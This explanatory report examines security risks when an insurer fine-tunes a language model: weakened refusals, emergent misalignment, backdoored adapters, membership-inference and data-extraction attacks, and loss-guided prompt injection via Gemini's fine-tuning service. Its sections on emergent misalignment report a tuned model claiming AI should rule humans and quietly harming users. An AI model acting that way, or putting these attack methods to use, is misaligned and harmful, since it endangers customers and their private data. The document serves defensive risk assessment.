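An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a system: the base model and its exact revision, every adapter, the datasets, the training and serving software, and the fingerprint of each file. Suppose a researcher reports a backdoor in a popular adapter that the insurer has merged into three assistants. The adapter's name may no longer appear in any file name, so the inventory is the quickest way to find all three. The inventory is only as complete as the information suppliers give, and it would miss the adapter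 if a publisher had merged it into a model without saying so. The insurer should therefore record who supplied each entry and which entries its own engineers have checked.

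## How fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training

In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning made the clean model comply with more harmful requests. None of the controls on downloaded files would have prevented this, because nobody had tampered with the model. The insurer could have the same problem even with a trustworthy base model, an honest contractor and 20,000 accurate conversations. The loss of safety varies greatly with the model and the training settings, and some recent tests found none.

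### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured the effect in two leading models of the time. They trained each model for one pass on public datasets of everyday requests and answers. Before and after this training, they sent each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of replies with the worst score.

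| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and did far more damage, bringing GPT-3.5 Turbo to 88.8%. The insurer is unlikely to train on harmful examples by accident, but it could easily produce the smaller effect without noticing.

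Larger training steps and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Safety consistently deteriorated more in replies about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than in the other categories. An insurer cares about fraud more than most companies do, so an average over all 11 categories could make its assistant look safer than it is.

### Where Cisco's "three times" comes from

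The harmful-response rates of 26% to 28% that Cisco reported come from a May 2024 study by Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco now owns. The team compared Llama-2-7B with three variants that Microsoft researchers had published for biomedicine, finance and law. The biomedical model was trained on abstracts of medical papers, and the financial model on a year of news about more than 7,000 stocks. The testers sent each model 250 queries from a public collection of jailbreaks, and people scored the replies from 0 to 4 for understanding, compliance and harmfulness.

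Cisco's headline is that the fine-tuned models were more than three times as susceptible to jailbreaks. This compares average compliance scores, which were 0.54 for the original and 1.66 to 1.73 for the variants. It does not mean that three times as many jailbreaks worked. Cisco also describes the variants as "over 22 times more likely" to give a harmful response, but 22 is a ratio of odds:

(0.264 / 0.736) ÷ (0.016 / 0.984) ≈ 22

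A rate of 26.4% is about 17 times as high as 1.6%, and the testers found this difference in models from a reputable publisher.

Robust Intelligence had a commercial interest, since its press release, *Fine-Tuning Breaks Model Alignment and Introduces New Vulnerabilities*, and Cisco's post both point readers to its validation product. The three variants had also undergone extended training on specialist text, which is more extensive training than the insurer plans. The study is decent evidence that the effect occurs in published models, but a poor guide to how large it would be in the insurer's assistant.

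### Newer models, and how much the settings matter

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models, including one the same size as the insurer's. They fine-tuned the models on Alpaca examples, either updating all the weights or using LoRA, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
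|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 9.1% |

The 75.4% is less alarming than it looks because the training that produced it also damaged the model's general performance. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after those 100 examples. After 5,000 it was 28.0%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Most teams would discard that model before testing its refusals.

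The LoRA result with 5,000 examples is more worrying for the insurer. That model kept an MMLU score of 65.3%, so it would have seemed to work normally, but it complied with 44.8% of harmful requests.

Li and colleagues found no such damage from ordinary training in two smaller models. They trained adapters for one pass over 5,000 Alpaca examples, whereas Guo and colleagues made five passes. After training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 95% of harmful requests, up from 82%, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused 99%, down from 100%.

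Li and colleagues' better-known result comes from a deliberate attack that overfits a model to ten harmless question-and-answer pairs. Refusals fell from 74% to 6% in the Llama model and from 100% to 22% in the Qwen model. A service that screens only the content of uploaded examples would have no reason to reject such data. However, the researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", so a damaged model that replied with nonsense would also have counted as complying. The true harm may therefore be smaller.

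How much fine-tuning weakens safety also depends on the base model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned two models on dialogue summaries. The rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4% in Llama-2-7B-Chat but only from 1.8% to 2.0% in Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. When the training data was school mathematics instead, the Llama model's rate reached only 3.3%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that process sound.

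Small differences between published results deserve little weight. Fraser and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety* (2025), found that seemingly trivial changes to a fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety scores. The insurer can't look up its own risk in published results, so it will have to test its model before and after training.

### Why refusals are so easy to lose

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

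P(harmful answer) = P(its first words) × P(the rest, given the first words)

Suppose a customer asks the insurer's assistant to help forge a medical receipt. Before safety training, the model might open with "Sure" with a probability of 0.9 and then continue harmfully with a probability of 0.8, so the probability of both is 0.72. Safety training could cut the first probability to 0.001 and leave the second unchanged. The combined probability falls to 0.0008, and the model looks safe. If fine-tuning later raises the first probability to 0.3, the combined probability rises to 0.24.

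Qi and colleagues (2024) provide good evidence for this account. They took a Llama-2 model without safety training and started its replies with a short apology and refusal, which reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they gave the safety-trained version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time. They also fine-tuned the safety-trained version on harmful examples and found that its predictions changed most for the first few tokens of a reply. Six training steps raised the share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%.

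The insurer's conversations contain no harmful answers, but nearly all of them open helpfully. Training on each one makes the model slightly more likely to open helpfully, and hardly any make it more likely to say "I'm sorry, I can't". This is a plausible way for harmless data to make a model refuse less often, though the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence about harmful data.

A second possible explanation is that fine-tuning accidentally disturbs the model's internal mechanism for refusing requests. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern in that list. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in a range of open chat models. Weakening it stopped the models refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. If refusal depends on a single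 direction, a training run could easily disturb it by accident, but the experiment doesn't show that harmless fine-tuning does so.

Guo and colleagues studied how harmless fine-tuning changes a model by measuring its tendency to refuse or comply at each layer. After fine-tuning, the tendency to refuse still grew through the layers, but the tendency to comply grew earlier and ended up stronger. They conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests but has lost the link between recognising them and refusing.

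Copying the final layer's state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the output depends almost entirely on that state, so copying it would carry over most of the difference wherever in the model it arose. A simpler test is more convincing. Starting the reply with an apology, without changing the weights, cut harmful replies from 59.6% to 2.1% in one fine-tuned model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

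A third explanation is general drift, in which fine-tuning shifts the model's internal representations broadly and safety is lost along with much else. Guo and colleagues reject drift as the cause after fine-tuning on 100 examples, because the signs of refusal survive and a little training restores the behaviour. After 5,000 examples, general knowledge had also declined, and they accept forgetting as part of the cause.

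*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other proposed causes, including similarity between the new data and the original safety data. Guo and colleagues tested the related idea that a few examples cause the damage by conflicting with the safety training. When they chose the 100 examples that conflicted least, the rate of harmful replies was still 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100, so careful selection reduced the loss of safety but left most of it.

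These accounts are more compatible than the debate between them suggests, because one describes where safety training acts in the reply and another describes where it acts in the model. The insurer cannot yet use any of them to predict how much fine-tuning on its 20,000 conversations will weaken the model's safety training.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has little to do with refusing. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning that it was insecure. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the tuned model gave dangerous advice or made claims such as that AI should rule over humans in about 20% of its answers, while the original model never did. *Safety Offset Learning*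 (2026) cites this as evidence that misalignment can spread beyond a narrow training task.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it for a security class. The broad change in behavior disappeared. It seems to have depended on what the original examples implied about the assistant, namely that it would quietly harm the person it was helping. Turner and colleagues later produced the same change with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice, in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

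Financial advice is close to the insurer's business. If the insurer's archive were full of agents talking customers out of valid claims, the assistant might learn to behave badly in ways that go beyond giving wrong answers about claims. But these experiments used datasets made almost entirely of bad answers, unlike a real archive, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a small share of bad replies. Testing only whether the assistant refuses harmful requests could miss the problem, because Betley and colleagues' model still refused most of the openly harmful ones.

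### Four ways to keep the safety training

The insurer can mix safety examples into the archive by writing requests that the assistant should refuse and pairing each with a good refusal. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250 safety examples cut harmful replies from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 left them at 22.1%, four times the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning.

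The timing of safety examples also matters. Guo and colleagues trained a Llama model on 256 safety examples before training it on harmless data. Its rate of harmful replies fell to zero, then rose to 85.7% after 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, higher than for the model without the extra safety examples. Adding refusals to the training data can also teach a model to refuse too much. Lee and colleagues' defence pairs each harmful request with a harmless version, which can limit this.

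Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2024 that teams fine-tune a model without safety instructions in the prompt template, then add them when the model goes live. This partly ties the newly learned behavior to a template that customers never use. The method takes almost no effort to try, but the live assistant works under instructions that weren't in its training, so its answers may get slightly worse. Tests that use the training template would also give the wrong result.

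BackdoorAlign, a related method, teaches a model to behave safely when a secret string precedes the conversation. Li and colleagues tested it against direct edits to the weights, an attack it was not designed for. The method often helped, but adding the secret string changed attack success by at most 3.7 percentage points, and that largest change was an increase.

**Constrain the updates.** If safety depends on the first few words, training can protect them. In 2024 Qi and colleagues multiplied the training signal for each token by a weight:

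weight = 2 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ = log(starting probability) − log(current probability)

At the start of training, Δ is zero and the weight is 1, as in ordinary training. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.20, so Δ is about −3. For the second to fifth tokens, β is 2 and the weight is 0.005, so learning nearly stops. For later tokens, β is 0.1 and the weight is 0.85, so learning continues almost normally.

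When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on dialogue summaries with this constraint, its rate of harmful replies was 3.2%, compared with 23.4% without it, and its summaries were nearly as good. Performance dropped more on school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it. The constraint also helped against harmful training data, but only a team or service that wants protection will use it. Someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals can train without it.

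SaLoRA, another constraint, keeps an adapter's changes away from the directions that matter most for safety. In Li and colleagues' tests, models trained with SaLoRA on harmless data refused 99% of harmful requests. When 5% of the training data was harmful, SaLoRA raised refusals only from 4% to 16% in the Llama model and from 6% to 12% in the Qwen model. It therefore suits an honest team that wants to avoid weakening a model's safety training by accident.

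A model's developer could also extend the original safety training further into the reply. Qi and colleagues added examples that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal, and the rate of harmful continuations after five tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard preference training, and does so well beyond the opening words. The insurer can't do this itself, but it can prefer a base model that still refuses harmful requests after a trial fine-tuning run.

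A model's safety training can be repaired after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues needed ten safety examples to bring harmful replies back to zero in a model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 in one fine-tuned on 5,000. Anyone can afford this, and for most teams it is probably the first thing to try. Scores on general tests mostly held up, though one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. Those tests might not reveal whether a model had started refusing harmless requests, so the insurer would have to check that separately. Repair is also much less dependable when the weakness is a planted backdoor.

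### Defences against the wrong attack

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it against the attack they designed it to stop. Li and colleagues instead tested defences against attacks from other phases of fine-tuning, using models with 1 to 4 billion weights. Antidote removes weights that seem to matter for harmful output. Safe LoRA adjusts an adapter towards the difference between the versions of a model with and without safety training. BEAT tries to detect inputs that contain a trigger.

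| Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from poisoned examples | Antidote, after training | Attack success fell from 84% to 44% in one model; no improvement in the other four |
| Backdoor from poisoned examples | Safe LoRA, after training | Fell by 8 to 26 points in four of five models |
| Backdoor from poisoned examples | BEAT, on incoming prompts | Caught at most 2% of triggered inputs when 5% of clean ones raised an alarm |
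| Backdoored adapter fused with a useful one | Safe LoRA, before fusing | Fell by about 4 points at most, leaving 87% to 93% |
| Backdoor in the numbers that represent each token | Three hardening methods, before the attack | 100% success in 24 of 27 tests, 98% in the others |

Antidote, an attempted repair, made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model much less safe. It raised the backdoor's success rate from 64% to 98%, and raised compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 88% when the trigger was absent. The model had never had safety training, so there was little for the repair to restore. Teams should test how well a model refuses before applying any defence that depends on refusals.

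Safe LoRA corrects adapter weights, so it can't remove a backdoor stored with the token representations. In a test against that kind of backdoor, Safe LoRA cut a Qwen model's accuracy at classifying news from 90% to 58%, and the trigger still worked 99.8% of the time.

The models were smaller than the insurer's, and many of the backdoor tests used only 50 harmful prompts, so the exact percentages may not carry over. A safer conclusion is that the insurer can learn very little about malicious adapters from a supplier's result against poisoned examples, so it needs a separate test for each type of attack.

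### A security flaw or a quality defect?

Suppose the insurer's June training run had no errors and no attacker interfered, but the assistant now refuses fewer requests. This may not seem like a security flaw, because nobody broke in, there is no faulty code to patch, and the original model sometimes failed too. On the strict reading of "attack surface", the chat box is also the same entry point it was in May.

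A weakness is a vulnerability if someone can exploit it, however it arose. In Howard and colleagues' example, the programmer who forgot the length check meant no harm. Promptfoo's *Optimization-Induced Safety Degradation* (2025), an entry in a testing company's database of model vulnerabilities, lists safety loss from harmless fine-tuning alongside deliberate attacks. The entry's only identifier is the company's internal number, so it shows only how one vendor classifies the problem.

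The answer depends on what the weakened assistant lets someone do:

- A customer asks an innocent question about medication and gets dangerous advice. There is no attacker, and this is a quality defect, possibly a grave one.
- The assistant starts refusing questions about claims for overdose treatment. This is also a quality defect.
- A customer gets help writing a scam email. This is misuse, and the insurer should want to stop it, but the customer gains no access to the insurer's data or money.
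- A customer uploads a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant, which used to ignore them, now requests a refund. An outsider has made the insurer's system act against its rules, so this is a security flaw.

One training run could cause all four, so the insurer can't treat "weaker refusals" as a single problem and send it only to the security team or only to the people who check the quality of answers.

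The software around the model can also change the classification. Suppose one in 100 undeserved refund requests succeeds before the June training run and one in ten succeeds after it. With refunds of £20, a policyholder who makes 100 such requests can expect £20 before the run and £200 after it. If the payment function allows only one refund per policy, the policyholder gets at most £20 in either case, even though the assistant has become worse at its job.

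## Leakage of the fine-tuning data

The 20,000 archived conversations contain names, addresses, policy numbers and medical details, which can leak through the assistant's replies or a copy of the adapter. Refunds are capped at £20 each, but no similar limit applies to how much personal data can leak. An outsider's chance of recovering these details depends largely on how much of the archive the model has memorised.

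### Why small private datasets are at special risk

Most of what the model learns from the archive is general, such as how agents explain a delayed payment. But no pattern predicts a policy number, so a model that hasn't stored its eight digits can at best give each one a probability of 0.1, for a total loss of −8 × ln 0.1 = 18.4. Training can lower that loss only by storing the number. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) similarly links word-for-word memorisation to rare data.

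Pre-training uses most of its text only a few times, whereas fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset. With three passes, each of the insurer's conversations contributes to three of the 1,875 training steps. A letter that appears in 20 conversations contributes to up to 60 steps.

Masking the customers' messages offers only partial protection, because agents often repeat a policy number or address in their replies to confirm it.

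### Extracting text by querying

The simplest way to extract training data is to have the model write freely many times and search the output for real records. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) tested this on models fine-tuned for ten passes on scientific papers. They generated 1,000 texts from each model and ran a plagiarism detector on them. When they updated all the weights of GPT-2 Small and repeated each training sample 20 times, over half of the generated texts paraphrased the training data. Nearly identical copies began to appear at five repeats. With LoRA, the detector found almost no copying even at 20 repeats.

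The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on conversations between patients and doctors, which resemble the insurer's archive. Fewer than five generated texts were similar enough in meaning to a training record to pass their threshold.

This is encouraging for the insurer, which uses LoRA on a model of the same size, but the comparison scored whole passages, so a new reply containing one real policy number could easily have been counted as original. Wang and Li also leave open whether stronger extraction attacks would do better. Segal and colleagues cite attacks that pushed commercial models out of their usual style of answering and increased leakage by orders of magnitude.

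### A membership test, step by step

In membership inference, the tester already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Suppose someone has copied the insurer's adapter, can download the public base model, and has the text of a complaint about addiction treatment. If they find that the complaint was in the archive, they learn that its writer was a customer.

1. They run the fine-tuned model over the complaint and calculate its average loss per token, say 1.9.
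2. They run the base model over the same text and get 2.6.
3. They subtract the first figure from the second, which gives 0.7. Fine-tuning has made the complaint less surprising by that amount.
4. They repeat these steps on similar texts that can't have been in the archive, and find that only 1% of them score above 0.6. Because 0.7 is above that threshold, they conclude that the complaint was in the archive.

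The base model serves as a reference because some texts are easy for any model to predict. "Thank you for your patience" has a low loss whether or not the insurer trained on it. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) found that removing the reference lowered their test's AUC from 0.837 to 0.569 on Pythia-2.8B, an open research model. AUC is the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random outside record, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

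Average loss does not clearly distinguish training texts from others, because fine-tuning also lowers a model's loss on texts it has never seen. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the loss fell by 0.393 per token on training texts and by 0.331 on similar outside texts. They therefore slid short windows along each text and counted how often the fine-tuned model had a lower loss than the original model.

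*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) tests whether a text was in the fine-tuning data by looking only at the tokens that the fine-tuned model still guesses wrong. At those positions, it compares the log probability that the fine-tuned model and the base model give the correct token. The score is the total of the increases divided by the total of the decreases. A high score suggests that the model trained on the text, because training raises the probability of the correct token even where it isn't yet the model's first choice.

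All these tests need the probability of each token, which the insurer's chat page doesn't show but someone with the adapter file can calculate. An attacker can also generate thousands of texts and use a membership test to pick out the ones that are probably real.

### Why the false-positive rate matters

A test's true-positive rate is the share of training records it identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of other records it wrongly flags. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidate records, 100 of which were in the training data, and can choose between two tests with hypothetical rates.

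| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 50% | 15% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average accuracy on the two groups | 70% | 57% |
| Training records found | 50 | 15 |
| Outside records wrongly flagged | 990 | About 10 |
| Chance that a flagged record is real | 5% | 60% |

Test A has the better average accuracy, but its list is 95% wrong, so an attacker can't do much with it. Test B finds fewer people but is right about most of them. A company that audits its model using only average accuracy could therefore miss a serious leak affecting a minority of customers.

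A test for identifying training records can have a higher AUC than another test but find fewer of those records at a low false-positive rate. Ilić and colleagues ran two older tests on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on XSum, a collection of news articles. A simple loss comparison had an AUC of 0.961, against 0.927 for the other test. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the loss comparison found only 14.7% of the training records, while the other test found 31.4%.

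### Full fine-tuning compared with adapters

Ilić and colleagues then used their own test to compare full fine-tuning with LoRA on XSum. The table gives the share of training records the test found at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

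LoRA leaked far less in every model, but the gap was smaller in larger models. The training data also made a large difference. With LoRA on Llama-2, the test found 46.7% of the records in a set of short news items and only 9.4% of those in a set of encyclopedia articles. The insurer shouldn't assume its own rate would be close to the lower figure.

Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA setting. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorisation increases with the adapter's rank and then levels off. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) applied 15 membership tests to three models and reached an AUC of 0.775 even with cautious training settings.

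These results are compatible with Wang and Li's finding of almost no copying, because a model can retain enough trace of a record for a test to detect it without ever reproducing the record.

Longer records are easier to recognise. When Chen and colleagues extended their texts from 64 tokens to 512, the share they recognised at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 1.9% to 13.5%. A customer who wrote a detailed account of an illness is therefore probably more exposed than one who asked when a claim would be paid.

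### Privacy backdoors

An attacker who can tamper with the base model can make membership inference much easier. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Privacy Backdoors* by training a model to memorise target records before the victim downloaded it. The victim's fine-tuning then reinforced the targets that were in the private dataset, while the model tended to forget the others. This widened the difference in loss that a membership test relies on.

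The main experiment used GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, and mixed personal records into encyclopedia text. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of target records found rose from 4.9% with a clean base model to 87.4% with the altered one. Both models had the same loss on ordinary text after fine-tuning, so a test of general quality wouldn't have revealed the tampering. With LoRA, the share of records found rose from 2.0% to 32.6%.

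Records that the attacker hadn't targeted also leaked more, at a rate of about 66%. (The paper prints this as 0.664%, but its tables give such rates as fractions.)

The attacker must already have the candidate records and needs probabilities from the finished model. Hiding most of the probabilities only partly helps. When Wen and colleagues could see only the five most likely tokens at each position, they still found 44.8% of the targets. But they repeated each personal record ten times in the training data, and their largest language model had 2.7 billion weights, so the rates could be quite different for the insurer. A stranger who publishes a base model is unlikely to have the insurer's conversations, though a former employee might.

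Later work removes the need for candidate records. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* describes how the maker of a base model can tamper with it before release and later recover the text of private training queries just by querying the fine-tuned model.

### No permission for each record

The insurer's database stores a customer number with every record. When customer A logs in, the application retrieves only rows with A's number, so customer B's records stay in the database. The rule is ordinary code and works the same way every time.

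Training the adapter on both customers' conversations removes that boundary. The influence of B's record is spread over about 44 million numbers in the adapter instead of being stored in its own row, and the serving software uses all of those numbers when it answers A. The insurer therefore cannot set a permission on B's record within the adapter.

An instruction in the system prompt can't reliably replace the lost access boundary. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that models can appear to respect access rules but fail on real data or detailed policies.

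Separate adapters would restore the boundary, since each would contain only what its users may see. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that separate adapters are expensive to train and poorly suited to changing permissions. If the insurer had 10,000 customers, their adapters would take up 880 gigabytes, and each would be trained on about two conversations. Separate adapters make more sense for a few stable groups, such as claims staff and sales staff.

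Retrieval is the better choice for facts about individual customers. When a customer asks a question, the application looks up their records and adds them to the prompt.

| | Training on customers' records | Retrieving them under permission checks |
|---|---|---|
| Where B's record is | Spread through the weights | In a database row |
| What keeps it from A | The model's tendency to withhold it | A query that returns only A's rows |
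| How to correct it | Retrain the model | Edit the row |
| What a stolen adapter exposes | Possibly B's record | Nothing from the database |

The permission check has to take the customer number from the login session. If the model supplied the number, a prompt injection could change it. If the check works, customer A might still trick the assistant into revealing its entire prompt, but the only customer records there would be A's own. Retrieval can still leak records through a faulty query or through logs that too many employees can read.

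The insurer can use both methods. It can fine-tune the assistant on conversations with personal details removed, to teach it tone and procedure, and have it retrieve addresses and claim histories when needed.

### Cleaning the data and filtering the replies

A removal tool removes only the personal data it recognises. If the archive contains 60,000 identifiers and the tool misses 1%, 600 remain. Context can also identify people, as when a conversation describes a rare illness in a small village. Segal and colleagues cite earlier research that reconstructed removed details from the surrounding text with high accuracy.

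Deduplication addresses the repetition that caused so much copying in Wang and Li's fully fine-tuned models, but it doesn't catch a policy number that appears in ten differently worded conversations. Segal and colleagues add that deduplication offers no formal guarantee.

Making fewer passes over the fine-tuning data also reduces leakage, but even one pass can leak a lot. In a fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, Ilić and colleagues identified 54.1% of the training records after one pass and 90.2% after three, at a 1% false-positive rate.

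An output filter can block any reply that contains a policy number other than the logged-in customer's. This takes little compute and is reliable for exact identifiers, but it would miss a paraphrase of someone's medical history. It also does nothing against a person who has the adapter and runs it without the filter.

Segal and colleagues propose changing the token probabilities before the software picks a token. Their method combines two fine-tuned models and assumes that at least one of them hasn't memorised the record in question. In their example with ten possible tokens, one model gives a memorised token a probability of 0.91, and the other gives every token 0.10. An older way of combining the models gives the memorised token a probability of 0.53. The new method compares relative probabilities instead, which reduces it to 0.15. It also resets most tokens to the base model's preferences.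 Segal and colleagues report no visible loss of quality, but the insurer would have to run two fine-tuned models and the base model for every reply.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

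Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy, because the results with and without the record must be more alike. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions to that limit.

Let S be the set of finished models for which a membership test returns "yes". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, the true-positive rate can't exceed 2.7% when ε is 1, or about 20% when ε is 3. When ε is 8, e^ε is 2,981, and the inequality sets no useful limit at that false-positive rate. Actual attacks may still have a much lower true-positive rate than the inequality allows.

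*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that later processing can't weaken the guarantee if it doesn't use the private data again. The insurer could merge or compress the adapter and keep the same ε.

The usual training method, DP-SGD, shrinks any example's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, so that no single conversation can change the weights much. It then adds random noise to hide the remaining influence. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that DP-SGD needs very large batches and a large enough dataset to produce useful results. The insurer's usual batches of 32 would probably be much too small.

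Differential privacy can reduce accuracy considerably. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares models' scores on downstream tasks with and without it. On one measure, Gemma-2-2B fell from 0.926 to 0.874 at an ε of 8 and to 0.871 at an ε of 3. Nearly all the loss had already occurred at 8, so a team that accepts it has little reason not to choose the stronger privacy of 3. The smaller VaultGemma-1B lost more. At an ε of 3, it fell from 0.907 to 0.825 on the same measure and from 0.922 to 0.595 on another. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy from choosing which parts of the model receive the noisy updates.

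The insurer also has to decide what counts as one record. If each conversation is a record and ε is 3, a customer with five conversations is protected only at an ε of 15, where e^ε is over three million. Treating all of a customer's conversations as one record avoids this but generally requires more noise to reach the same ε.

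## The fine-tuning service and the deployed application as interfaces

Differential privacy limits what outsiders can learn from a finished adapter, but a hosted fine-tuning service still receives the conversations, so the insurer has to trust the provider. The provider also has reason to be wary of its customers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts the fine-tuning customer as one of six classes of attacker against hosted models. An attacker of this kind typically wants to remove a model's refusals or plant a behaviour in it.

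### A job from upload to release

Suppose the insurer runs its June training on a hosted service and uploads a file with one conversation per line. The provider can then check who owns the account, whether the file has the right format and how many examples it contains. A minimum size offers little protection. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at ten examples, and Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten harmful ones.

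The provider can then screen the content. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which dates from the GPT-4o period, describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure. None of these categories covers false statements about a policy, so poisoned conversations like the contractor's would pass.

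During training, the provider runs its own code on its own machines and decides which settings customers may change. In Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, these include the number of passes over the data, the size of the adapter and a multiplier on the recommended learning rate. The provider can reject values outside a safe range. It also reports measurements such as the loss, which show customers whether the model is still learning, and chooses how detailed those reports are.

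The provider then tests the finished model for safety. OpenAI assesses it in 13 categories, including illicit advice, self-harm and sensitive data, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks it on similar grounds, using thresholds that customers can't change. These tests check for harms that the provider forbids, not for whether the insurer's assistant gives the right payment deadline. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations.

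After release, the provider of a closed model still holds the weights, so it can filter requests and replies and withdraw the model if a problem appears. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that content screening and tests of the tuned model can both miss a malicious job, which makes these controls an important backstop.

### What the loss values gave away

The interface through which a fine-tuning service reports loss values is an exit point, because data leaves the system through it. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fun-tuning* that this exit point could help an attacker who had no interest in the tuned model. Some vendors of closed models had already restricted access to token probabilities, because attackers can use them to improve a malicious prompt by trial and error. The losses from Google's Gemini fine-tuning service provided similar information about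 the base model.

Labunets and colleagues used the losses to build prompt injections, which are texts that make a model follow an attacker's instructions. They compared three versions on two older Gemini models. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Injection | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Existing, mostly hand-written | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| With random changes | 61.3% | 43.8% |
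| With changes guided by the losses | 82.0% | 65.3% |

Random changes account for a little under half of the improvement, and the leaked losses account for the rest. Against the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, injections built on Gemini 1.5 Flash worked 89.0% of the time when guided by the losses and 85.5% when changed at random, a difference too small to mean much. The newer model followed injected instructions so readily that an attacker hardly needed the losses. Attacks meant to send users to a phishing site succeeded only about 10% to 20% of the time on the two original models.

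Labunets and colleagues told Google about their findings in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted the learning rate and set a minimum batch size of four so that customers could no longer match a reported loss to a single example.

Such restrictions make the service less useful to honest customers, because the best learning rate depends on the dataset and a low one often makes training more stable. Labunets and colleagues therefore doubt that providers can solve the problem by taking away control over settings. They may be too pessimistic about the batch size, at least for the insurer, whose batches already contain 32 conversations. A customer with only 50 examples would notice the restriction more.

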